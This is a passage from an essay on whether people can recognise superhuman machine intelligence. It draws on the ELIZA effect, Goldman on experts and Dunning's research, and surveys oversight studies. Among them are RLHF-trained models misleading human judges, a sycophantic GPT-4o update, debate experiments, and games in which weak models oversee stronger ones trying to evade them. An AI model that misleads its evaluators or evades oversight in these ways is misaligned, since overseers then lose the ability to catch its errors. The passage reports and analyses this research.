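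Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, so she knew it was only a computer program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues, who had built a similar program, suggested in 1966 that a computer system could treat several hundred patients an hour. If hospitals had acted on this suggestion, society would have come to depend on a machine that nobody should have trusted to treat patients.

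The ELIZA effect is the habit of reading understanding into a program's replies. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Noema's *The Model Is The Message* finds a good deal of "follow the leader" in his transcripts, since the chatbot's replies depended on what he had already typed. Sentience differs from superior ability, but a fluent conversation can persuade people of either without establishing it.

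The name "artificial intelligence" may encourage such mistakes. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers systems that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, transcribe speech and match faces, and the shared label makes it seem that one technology can do all of these things. A success in biology can then make people trust an unrelated chatbot. Her objection is somewhat weaker now that a single model can translate, write software and prove theorems. Headlines can cause the same confusion. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a critique of a Nature headline with that wording, points out that the claim rested on particular benchmarks.

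People can recognise machine intelligence too early or too late by making the same mistake, judging all of a machine's abilities by the one they notice most. ELIZA's users saw fluent replies and assumed understanding. Someone who sees a chatbot get a simple chart wrong may assume that it can't do advanced mathematics. Both inferences would be sound if abilities were a single quantity, so we would expect these mistakes if Kelly is right that they are not.

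### Better at everything

Kelly's argument has a gap, however. A machine that is better than people at every kind of thinking is superior to them even if no single scale of intelligence exists. The scores in this invented example show why:

| | Mathematics | Planning | Judging people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| Machine A | 95 | 60 | 40 |
| Machine B | 95 | 75 | 85 |

With equal weights, the human averages about 67 and machine A 65. If mathematics counts double, the human averages 62.5 and machine A 72.5. Neither is better overall until someone chooses the weights. Machine B beats the human under any non-negative weights, as long as at least one is above zero. Choosing weights to favour an idle agent, as Leike and Hutter did, could not change that result.

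Kelly could answer that the list of abilities is endless, so nobody can check them all. But a ministry deciding whether to let a machine plan its railways needs it to have only the abilities that job requires. The definition of "generally superhuman" is also easier to meet than the standard machine B meets, because it requires superiority at nearly all intellectual tasks, not all of them.

A more serious doubt is that a machine like B may be unlikely. If ten abilities were unrelated, and a machine had an even chance of beating the best human at each, its chance of winning all ten would be 1 in 1,024. For 30 abilities, it would be about one in a billion. Machines like B would be extremely rare unless abilities tended to improve together.

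### Scores that rise together

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He attributed this to a common factor, which psychologists call g. AI models show a similar pattern. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analysed dozens of language models' scores on standard benchmarks and found that one component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Late in 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI also found a dominant general component, along with a smaller one that distinguished Claude models, which were relatively strong at agentic tasks and weak at vision and mathematics.

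Epoch's general index relies on this pattern. It works much like the Elo system, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Each model has an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known results, then rescales them.

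The method gives every model one number by design, so the index alone cannot prove that ability has one dimension. Versions of the index for single subjects are more informative. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, both close to the 166 that Lee gave it overall, as a common factor would predict. But the six-point gap between the two subjects is about as large as the gap between successive releases. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, released in March and April 2026, are five points apart in cybersecurity, so a model's best subject can be about one release ahead of its worst.

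A common factor may also appear because something else raises unrelated abilities together. Among children aged 4 to 14, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models generally use more computing power and better data, which could improve many unrelated abilities at once. The cause hardly matters for recognition, because if abilities keep rising together, a machine that is better at everything becomes much more likely than the one-in-a-billion calculation implies.

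But the common factor only measures models against one another, not against people. A machine's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's, so it will still overtake people at different times in different tasks. Suppose its scores range from 30 points above the best humans to 20 points below them, and all rise by 10 points a year. Then it overtook the best humans at its strongest task three years ago and will overtake them at its weakest two years from now. The "threshold" is therefore a five-year period, the 50-point spread divided by 10 points a year. If progress were five times as fast, the change would take one year and look much more like a single event.

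### How unevenness can hide superiority

People may take longer to recognise superhuman intelligence in a machine whose abilities are uneven. An editor who checks a machine's drafts, for example, spends her time on the errors, because sound paragraphs need no attention. After a year she remembers the hundred mistakes but not the thousand pages that were better than her own. Kelly similarly remarked in his essay that nobody calls Google superhuman, although its memory far exceeds any person's, because people can do many other things better.

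Formal tests can repeat this pattern. Epoch had good reason to drop the chart-making task once a model could do it, but an evaluation that drops every mastered task will only contain tasks that models fail. An insurance office might have 20 kinds of work. Each year a machine masters four of them, and the manager removes those from the annual review. After four years the machine does 16 of the 20, the staff who used to do them have left, and the review covers only the four tasks the machine still fails.

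The manager judged the machine by its weaknesses, even though the office had come to depend on it for its strengths. Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions can therefore support the view that recognition comes late, though he didn't intend it to. A machine can be indispensable for most of its work and still have an obvious flaw that people cite as proof that it is inferior. The manager could have avoided this mistake by keeping all 20 tasks in the review and recording how the machine compared on each with the best person who had ever done it.

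## Whether people can judge ability above their own

The manager of an insurance office who wants to compare a machine with the best person who ever did a job needs a judge who can tell which of two pieces of work is better. For open-ended work, such as a new pricing policy, the judge may be less able than both the machine and the person. If weaker judges can't tell excellent work from good work, machines could surpass people at open-ended tasks without any individual noticing.

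Socrates raises this problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one.

### How a novice can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up Socrates' question for modern specialists. He asked how a novice, while remaining a novice, can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust, and he discussed five kinds of evidence:

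- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
- signs of self-interest or bias
- the experts' track records

Goldman had human experts in mind, and some of this evidence is worth much less when the expert is a machine.

A novice can't check most of an expert's premises but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman took this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He put less trust in quick, smooth replies, because practised debaters give them too. Such replies are almost no evidence of expertise in a language model, which replies fluently to any question. A model's stated confidence can be just as uninformative. In a talk printed in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), the psychologist David Dunning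 cited results from April 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very specialised questions. The worst chatbots got 3% right but put their accuracy at over 80%.

Agreement among experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman showed this with probabilities. Let X and Y stand for two experts' each believing a claim H. The strength of their joint support for H is

P(X, Y | H) / P(X, Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

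Suppose each expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A novice who starts at even odds on a claim should move to 4 to 1, or 80%, when the first expert accepts it. If a second expert judges independently and also accepts it, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second expert just repeats the first, the novice should stay at 80%, because the repetition adds no evidence.

A thousand copies of one AI model therefore count as a single adviser. Models from different companies are more independent, but less so than they appear. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, independent errors would match about a third of the time.

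Credentials are also much weaker evidence of ability for machines than for people. Machines' abilities are uneven, so one that passes a medical exam may still be bad at taking a patient's history. And once a machine surpasses every specialist, there is no one more skilled to appraise it.

A novice can still use evidence of self-interest to discount an AI company's claims about its own model. Goldman's example of such evidence was a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The model's answers are harder to assess this way, because a model has no salary or shares and any bias comes from training that the novice never saw.

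Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. His example was a prediction that an eclipse of the sun will be visible in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Today only people with special knowledge can tell whether that is true, but on the day anyone there will be able to. If someone is repeatedly right about predictions of this kind, a novice can infer that they have some special way of knowing, without learning what it is.

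This kind of evidence is easy to gather for machines, because testers can give a machine thousands of questions whose answers they already know. A human expert would need years to answer as many. But each record covers only one version of the machine, whereas a surgeon's record describes the same surgeon for decades. Epoch AI, for example, tested Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and its successor in November. Goldman accepted that trust can pass from proven experts to the people they train, and users can similarly trust a new model because the company's earlier models did well. This inference is weaker, since a new version can be worse at some tasks.

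One objection to Goldman's list is that a novice already needs some expertise to use it. To count independent experts, for example, the novice has to know who qualifies as an expert and who learned from whom. The objection mostly doesn't apply to track records when anyone can check the outcome, as with a predicted eclipse. But track records don't help with decisions that nobody can score, such as a pension reform, so the novice has to judge the work itself.

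### Why people underrate the best

Dunning, best known for his research with Justin Kruger on poor performers who overrate themselves, has also studied how people judge those who are better than they are. In SmartPlanet's *Q&A* interview, he described experiments in which people took a test of logical reasoning and then estimated how many questions other students had answered correctly. Participants recognised when a student had got about 4 out of 20 right, but they thought a student who had got all 20 right had got only 12 or 13. Offering up to $50 for correct estimates made no difference, so laziness is an unlikely explanation. Dunning gave no sample size.

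He has called this the Cassandra quandary, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. He argues that it happens because when a judge's own answer is wrong and the other student's is right, the judge sees only that they disagree and marks the other student down.

An example shows why this would affect the best students but not the worst. A judge might mark a test of 20 questions, each with five options, by comparing every paper with their own answers, 12 of which are right. A perfect paper would match the judge's answers only on those 12 questions, so it would score 12. A student who guesses at random would score about 4, however many of the judge's answers were wrong. A judge with 16 right answers would give the perfect paper 16 but would still give the guesser about 4. This fits Dunning's remark that everyone can agree on who the poor performers are but not on who the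 top performers are.

A judge using this method would give their own paper 20 out of 20. A superhuman machine would look worse than the judge, because it would lose marks whenever it was right and the judge was wrong. Real judges aren't quite so rigid, since a good explanation can persuade them that they were mistaken. The arithmetic applies best when they see only a conclusion and can't check it independently.

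Kruger and Dunning ran a similar test in their original 1999 experiments. They asked 36 students who had scored in the top or bottom quarter on a grammar test to mark five classmates' papers. The top students' marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. The bottom students also did not lower their opinion of their own papers after seeing better ones. The sample was small, but the results fit those of the logic experiments.

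The more famous finding about self-assessment has attracted statistical criticism. Researchers have often used one test both to sort people by skill and to check their opinions of themselves. Luck affects every test, so the bottom group will include some people who had a bad day, whose opinions of themselves will look inflated even if they are accurate. Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala made this criticism in *The Psychologist*. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, replied that when other researchers sorted economics students by their earlier grades instead, the effect shrank but did not disappear. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) answered him in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*.

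That dispute has little bearing on how people judge others, because in the logic experiments the researchers knew how many answers each test paper had right. A different statistical concern does apply, which is that nobody can overestimate a perfect score, so any error lowers the average estimate. But if judges had just been guessing towards the middle of the scale because they were unsure, they would also have overrated the student with 4 right, and according to Dunning they didn't.

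Dunning (2015) extended the claim to ideas in a later review, *On Identifying Human Capital*, and concluded that most people fail to recognise superior ones. His favourite example in the SmartPlanet interview was Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which flopped when it came out and half a century later replaced *Citizen Kane* at the top of a British Film Institute poll. There is no objective test of a film's quality, so nobody can prove that the first audiences were wrong, but the example suggests that people can mistake originality for a fault.

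Readers of poetry may make the same mistake. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that non-expert readers rated poems by ChatGPT 3.5, by then an old model, above poems by ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson. They suggested that readers found the machine's poems easier to understand and mistook the difficulty of the human ones for incoherence. Such readers could mistake a mediocre machine for a genius and overlook a much better one because its work was strange.

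### What happens when machines learn to win approval

A judge who knows less than a machine also has trouble noticing when the machine is wrong. In his talk, Dunning described asking people whether scientific headlines were true. One group saw a claim such as "Most food in the United States is genetically modified", and another saw its opposite. If 70% accept a claim, only 30% should accept its opposite, but people tended to accept each version more than half the time. Knowledge of science helped them somewhat to recognise true claims and much more to reject false ones.

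Common training methods can make this weakness matter more. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, this process can reward the model for producing them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on human judges by having people assess answers from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five people assessed answers to two-choice questions about long passages, with three minutes for each question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering assessed programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. For the reading task, the researchers tried two sources of ratings for RLHF, one specific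 to such questions and one based on users' general preferences between chatbots.

| Task and source of ratings | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up by 18.3 points |

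The models barely improved at the tasks, although people approved of their work more often. With the specific ratings, judges ended up wrong on 58.5% of questions that had only two possible answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The judges were short of time rather than ability. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), which most adults take a quarter of an hour to read. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit. A manager who has to approve forty machine-written reports before lunch is in much the same position, even if she could have written every one herself.

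In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the study's code. The program that predicted the ratings for the reading task was not given the passages, so it could not reward correct answers. The model itself received extracts so short that 86–88% of its training questions could not be answered from them. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. They did not repeat the human study, the other reading experiment or the programming one.

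The study is therefore poor evidence about what normal training does to a model, but it is still some evidence about judges. People were wrong more often than before when they assessed answers from a model that had mostly been unable to learn the truth and had been trained to get approval instead. Chandna and colleagues accept that such incentives exist, and that optimising for users' feedback has caused misleading behaviour in commercial products.

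### Can ordinary users rank the leading models?

The general ratings that Wen and colleagues used came from Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, helped to start in 2023. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings.

Early evidence was encouraging. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, found that users' votes agreed with experts' choices 72% to 83% of the time, not far below the 79% to 90% agreement between two experts. But the comparisons set GPT-4 Turbo against clearly weaker models, and users may find it harder to tell which of two models is better when both handle everyday questions well.

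Suppose model A can solve hard problems that model B cannot, but only 4% of users' questions are that hard. Both models do well on the other 96%, and the votes on those split evenly. A then wins 4% + 48% = 52% of the votes, a lead of 14 rating points. With 10,000 votes the site could be confident that A was better, but nobody could tell from the ratings how far ahead A was on hard problems. A machine could become superhuman at research mathematics and hardly move in a ranking based on requests for recipes and cover letters.

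Voters also reward qualities other than ability. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which the company had optimised for conversation, took second place in the Arena. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd when the site added it. The same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. OpenAI said that users in early trials had seemed to like the update, while some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

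So ordinary users can rank models when the differences show up in the questions they ask. But they are poor judges of how far a model exceeds their needs, and superhuman ability lies beyond those needs.

### Giving the judge an opponent to listen to

A judge who can't find the flaw in an answer may recognise it when someone else points it out. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. Two language models that could see the passage argued for different answers before a judge who couldn't, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question. When a weaker language model acted as judge, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges also became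 more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which suggests the correct answer was easier to argue for in this setting.

The opponent accounts for part of the gain. Michael and colleagues (2023) ran similar debates between people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser who argued for the correct answer only half the time. But Parrish and colleagues (2022) found no improvement when they gave readers, under a time limit, short written arguments for both sides of hard questions.

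More recent work suggests that debate can help people who already hold strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges were about 10% more accurate after hearing two AI advisers argue than after hearing from one. The gain was larger for people who started with mainstream beliefs (15.2%) than for sceptics (4.7%).

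In the reading experiments, though, the judges lacked information that the debaters could supply. Anyone who had read the story could have answered many of the questions. A judge facing a superhuman machine may have every relevant fact and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the two situations separately in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker language models as judges. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, judges did better with debate than on their own. When both sides had the same information, as in mathematics problems, the results were mixed. Debate has therefore helped most when the judge lacked evidence, which is the easier problem to solve.

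The opponent also has to be able to find the flaw. No human could do this against a machine that surpassed everyone, so the opponent would have to be a second machine. If the two machines share blind spots, as the research on correlated errors suggests they may, the second will miss some of the first's flaws and the judge will never hear about them.

### How quickly judges fail as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models of different strengths play four games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one that is trying to evade its oversight. The games were the party game Mafia, a debate, a search for hidden flaws in computer code, and a war game. They took each model's general ability from its Chatbot Arena rating and estimated how skill at each game depends on it. They modelled skill as flat at first, because very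 weak models can't play at all, then rising with general ability, and finally levelling off.

For a gap of 400 general rating points, they estimated these chances that the oversight would succeed:

- Debate: 51.7%
- Mafia: 13.5%
- Hidden flaws in code: 10.0%
- War game: 9.4%

Under the standard chess rating formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 9%, so in three of the four games the overseer did little better than such a player would. The overseer scored higher in Debate, but a judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing.

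Engels and colleagues also studied chains, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. A chain works only if each step is very reliable. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of four succeeds 81% of the time (0.95⁴). But if the overseer's chances follow the chess formula, a step of 100 points succeeds only 36% of the time and a chain of four less than 2%, which is worse than overseeing a model 400 points stronger directly.

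These results suggest that a superhuman machine's mistakes would be hard to catch, but recognising its superiority is a different problem. An overseer that loses nine war games out of ten has good evidence that its opponent is stronger, but one that loses the code game learns nothing from the loss unless someone later finds the flaw. The games also assume that the machine works against its overseer, whereas one trying to demonstrate its ability could choose problems whose answers people can check.

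### Smaller pieces and visible outcomes

Some tasks that are too large for a person to judge can be split into parts small enough to judge. In 2021 Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books in this way. It summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People who had not read the book could judge each step, because they only had to compare a short text with its summary.

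Small mistakes add up, however. If a judge is right about each step 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the judge will be right about all 50 steps of a plan only 36% of the time. Other tasks can't be split into parts that can be judged separately. A city's new bus routes, parking charges and school hours may each look sensible to the person who checks them, but together leave thousands of children without a bus to school. To notice this, someone has to understand how the parts affect each other, and in a large plan the machine may be better at that than its judges.

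Outcomes can make up for much of what a judge doesn't understand, as Goldman's eclipse example illustrates, but only if people record them. Even then, people may not believe the record. Dunning cited a recent study in which chess players believed, on average, that their rating understated their true ability by as much as 180 points. A player who was right about this would score 74% against opponents with the same rating, but these players have been scoring about 50%.

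Becker, Rush and colleagues found a similar error about AI in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but comparing the recorded times showed that it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold. Still, the programmers got the direction of the effect wrong, even though they had just used the tools on work they understood very well.

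## Whether a society can comprehend what no member can

The experiments on debate and oversight paired one judge at a time with a stronger mind. But the members of a society may together understand something that none of them understands alone. Lem came close to this question in *Summa Technologiae*, just before his argument about human controllers, when he asked what people could do with a theory that a machine had written.

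### Theories too large to read

Lem considered three answers to the question of whether machine thought can exceed the limits of the human intellect:

- It can't, perhaps because no system can be more intelligent than a human. Lem found this very improbable. He suspected that people are rather ordinary as intelligent beings, because evolution selected them for a fairly small number of traits.
- It can, but only as a mathematics teacher exceeds her pupils. Children understand Euclid's geometry although they could never have discovered it, so people would always be able to understand what the machines were doing and why.
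- It can, and some of what machines discover will be more than people can grasp at all.

Lem reached the last answer by rejecting the comparison with a teacher. A teacher didn't invent the geometry she teaches, but the machine he had in mind would create theories, as a scientist does, and would handle far more variables than any scientist can. Physicists can study atoms and solid bodies separately, but in a society, Lem argued, individuals may decide what happens at one moment and masses at the next, so a theory of society has to cover every level at once.

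Such a theory might take the form of a system of equations. Lem compared reading it to reading the genetic information in an egg cell, which might fill an encyclopedia. A biologist could understand that encyclopedia because she would already know the chemistry and embryology behind it, but readers of the machine's theory would have to learn its language and rules from nothing. They might also run out of time, as with a bacterium that divides hundreds of times while someone reads a transcription of its contents. Or the equations might be too large to keep in mind.

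People could ask the machine for a simpler version of its theory. Lem expected each simpler version to leave out part of the theory and still be too complicated. He recalled a fairy tale in which a sage brings a king a library on a herd of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few large books that a slave can carry, and every version is too much for the king.

Lem feared that the simplifications would never produce anything readable, but he gave no proof of this. He also wrote throughout of what "man" can grasp, as if a single reader had to understand the whole theory.

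### Understanding spread over many people

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that much scientific knowledge rests on evidence that no one person has in full. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how long certain subatomic particles last. No physicist on the team could have done the work alone or vouched for all of it. In Hardwig's view, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or a community can know something that none of its members knows. Both options imply that it can be rational to rely on colleagues instead of thinking everything through oneself.

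The classification of finite simple groups is an even larger example. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups can't be broken down into smaller groups, and all finite groups are built from them, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification sorts every finite simple group into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which fills more than 10,000 pages.

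Hardwig's argument is about knowledge, and a community could know that the classification is true without understanding it. One practical test of understanding is to pick any step in the proof and ask why it holds. If somebody can answer, and the questioner can find that person and has grounds to trust them, the community comprehends the proof in a useful sense.

By this test, the community's understanding of the proof was incomplete for two decades. Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one case depended on an unfinished manuscript. Most mathematicians assumed that someone else had dealt with it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of about 1,200 pages. Shared understanding can also disappear when the people who hold it retire, which is one reason specialists have spent decades rewriting the full proof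 in a shorter form.

Could a team read one of Lem's theories in the same way? Suppose a theory has 10 million equations and a reader needs a minute for each. One person working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take 83 years, while 1,000 people splitting the equations equally would take a month. But each person would have read only 10,000 equations, and for about 99.9% of all pairs of equations, no one would have read both. If the theory depends on how its equations affect each other, the team could read all of it and still miss nearly everything important.

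The classification suited a team because its proof divides into cases that specialists could handle separately. Lem's theory of society, as he describes it, can't be divided this way. Whether many people can comprehend what one can't therefore depends less on a theory's size than on whether it can be divided.

### Whether any idea is closed to people

The physicist David Deutsch is much more optimistic, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. A universal computer can carry out any calculation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that human thought has a similar universality, because people can keep creating new explanations without limit. On this view, another mind could surpass people only in speed and memory, both of which people can increase with machines.

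Lem worries about slow readers and overloaded memory, limits that Deutsch considers temporary. But a civilisation may not have "enough time", and adding memory to a machine doesn't make anyone understand a theory. With unlimited time and paper, a clerk could carry out every step of the computer check of the Riemann proof by hand and still know only that the proof is valid.

A less ambitious hope is that people will keep up by working with machines. An article in The Conversation argued in 2014 that people will always use improved AI to improve themselves, and that people and machines together will beat either alone. Its evidence was that the best chess players at the time were teams of humans and computers. That example is out of date because the best chess programs now gain nothing from a human partner. But people who contribute nothing to a machine's work might still understand it if the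 machine explains it well.

The philosopher Colin McGinn doubts that people could understand everything, whatever help they had. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he argued that minds are products of biology and that each can form only a limited range of concepts. Monkeys can grasp some ideas that rats can't, and people can grasp some that monkeys can't. McGinn believed that people can't understand how brains produce consciousness. If he was right about such limits, a society couldn't overcome them by adding members, since even a thousand monkeys would understand no more quantum theory than one monkey does.

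Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that monkeys can't understand the questions either, so they aren't puzzled by them. People do understand the question about consciousness, which suggests that the answer isn't beyond them in the same way. But Dennett's reply implies that if some ideas are beyond people, nobody will have noticed that they are missing.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer expects a superintelligent AI to have options that people could never have thought of. He can't give an example, since any option he could describe would be one that people can conceive, so he imagines humans who serve the interests of ants and writes their memoirs. In one memoir, the humans may only give the ants information. They can communicate where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless against a fungus. In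 another, the humans may act, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

An ant colony can do many things that no single ant can, such as finding a short path to food, but no colony has the concept of an infection. Pooling what members understand helps only if they have, or can acquire, the concepts the task requires.

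People can acquire concepts in a way ants can't. Nobody in 1600 had heard of bacteria, and now teachers explain them to eight-year-olds. Conitzer allows that researchers who hope to direct such an AI may be imagining a smaller gap between it and people than between people and ants. His memoirs describe what would follow if the two gaps were comparable, and only evidence about actual machines can indicate whether they are.

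### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The most direct experiment so far used chess, where machines have been superhuman for about twenty years. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

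The researchers treated an idea as a direction in the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes as it considers a position. They took a line of play the program chose and a worse line it rejected, and looked for the simplest vector v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each move, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal numbers along the chosen line and the rejected one. An idea that the program wants to avoid reverses the inequality. The researchers then discarded 97.6% of the candidates while testing whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn them from examples. They removed a further 27.1% of the rest because the ideas did not appear to be specific to AlphaZero's games. Fewer than one in fifty survived.

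In one position that illustrates a surviving idea, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour looks like a waste of time, but the pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White stands better after this sacrifice but would be lost if Black had not pushed the pawn.

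Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines of play, and then solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody explained the ideas in words. All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Of the 13 ideas, they did better on eight afterwards, the same on three and worse on two.

This evidence is modest because only four grandmasters took part, no comparison group solved the puzzles without the lesson, and the grandmasters may have improved simply because they had learned to expect strange moves. Answers were also counted as right only if they matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the examples of an idea have in common. The grandmasters could often see why a particular move worked, but nobody could state the general idea behind it, so what they learned was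 partly a skill and did not yet amount to a theory.

Still, the result counts against Lem's picture of a machine whose discoveries nobody can read. AlphaZero resembled the kind of teacher he thought the comparison left out, one that had worked out the subject for itself, and its pupils learned something. The conditions were favourable: the pupils were among the best in the world, the pieces were familiar, and the researchers had selected ideas for being teachable. (The 97.6% they discarded isn't a measure of what people can't learn. Some candidates were ideas that players already knew, or applied to only one position.)

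### How specialists took in the Unique Games proof

Mathematics in 2026 provided a larger test, because machines produced important results faster than people could read them. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems like colouring a map under rules that match the possible colours of neighbouring regions one to one. For example, a rule might require the second region to be blue if the first is red, and green if the first is blue. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because a colour for one region determines its neighbours' colours, and so on across the map.

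Khot's conjecture implies that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish maps on which 99% of the rules can hold together from maps on which at most 1% can. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

This also matters for problems other than colouring. For example, an engineer might want to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from 1995 always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing slightly more is NP-hard.

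Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, an MIT expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have proved it. Three days later, he and two students posted 95 pages on a weaker result, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, according to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released the proof with 721 other manuscripts. The next day, it withdrew three of them because of sign errors and patched 14 more.

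The Unique Games proof came with a Lean-checked version. But the day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs appeared to have been understood by anyone yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, told him that the paper was "impossible to read" without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what the central construction was supposed to guarantee, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

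That construction is a code. In proofs of this kind, researchers often write each possible answer as a long, redundant string, then check a few places in the string, with some random noise, to test whether it really encodes an answer. Specialists knew two standard codes for this, but the model used neither and built a new one recursively. Moshkovitz called it "some alien craziness" and added that people had a lot to learn from the aliens.

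People had begun learning from the proofs within weeks. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) used AI to read the proofs of 38 prominent problems from the release, one at a time, and identify the new ideas in each. As Xie describes the new code, the noise rarely changes what an honest decoder reads but appears in any large enough family of linear functions, so an existing theorem can complete the argument. Xie also took a lemma from another proof in the release, about circuits three layers deep, and used it to prove a new result for circuits of every fixed depth. A reader can evidently use part of a machine's proof without mastering all of it. However, Xie did not rerun the Lean checks and regards the judgements of novelty as provisional.

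Among the 38 problems, Xie repeatedly found established methods in new settings, but no new theory on the scale of the great frameworks of modern geometry. This is some evidence against a gap like the one between people and ants, because the proofs consist mostly of concepts that mathematicians already have. The evidence isn't strong, because the model had learned from human mathematics and had to write its proofs in that language, so ideas foreign to it had little chance of appearing.

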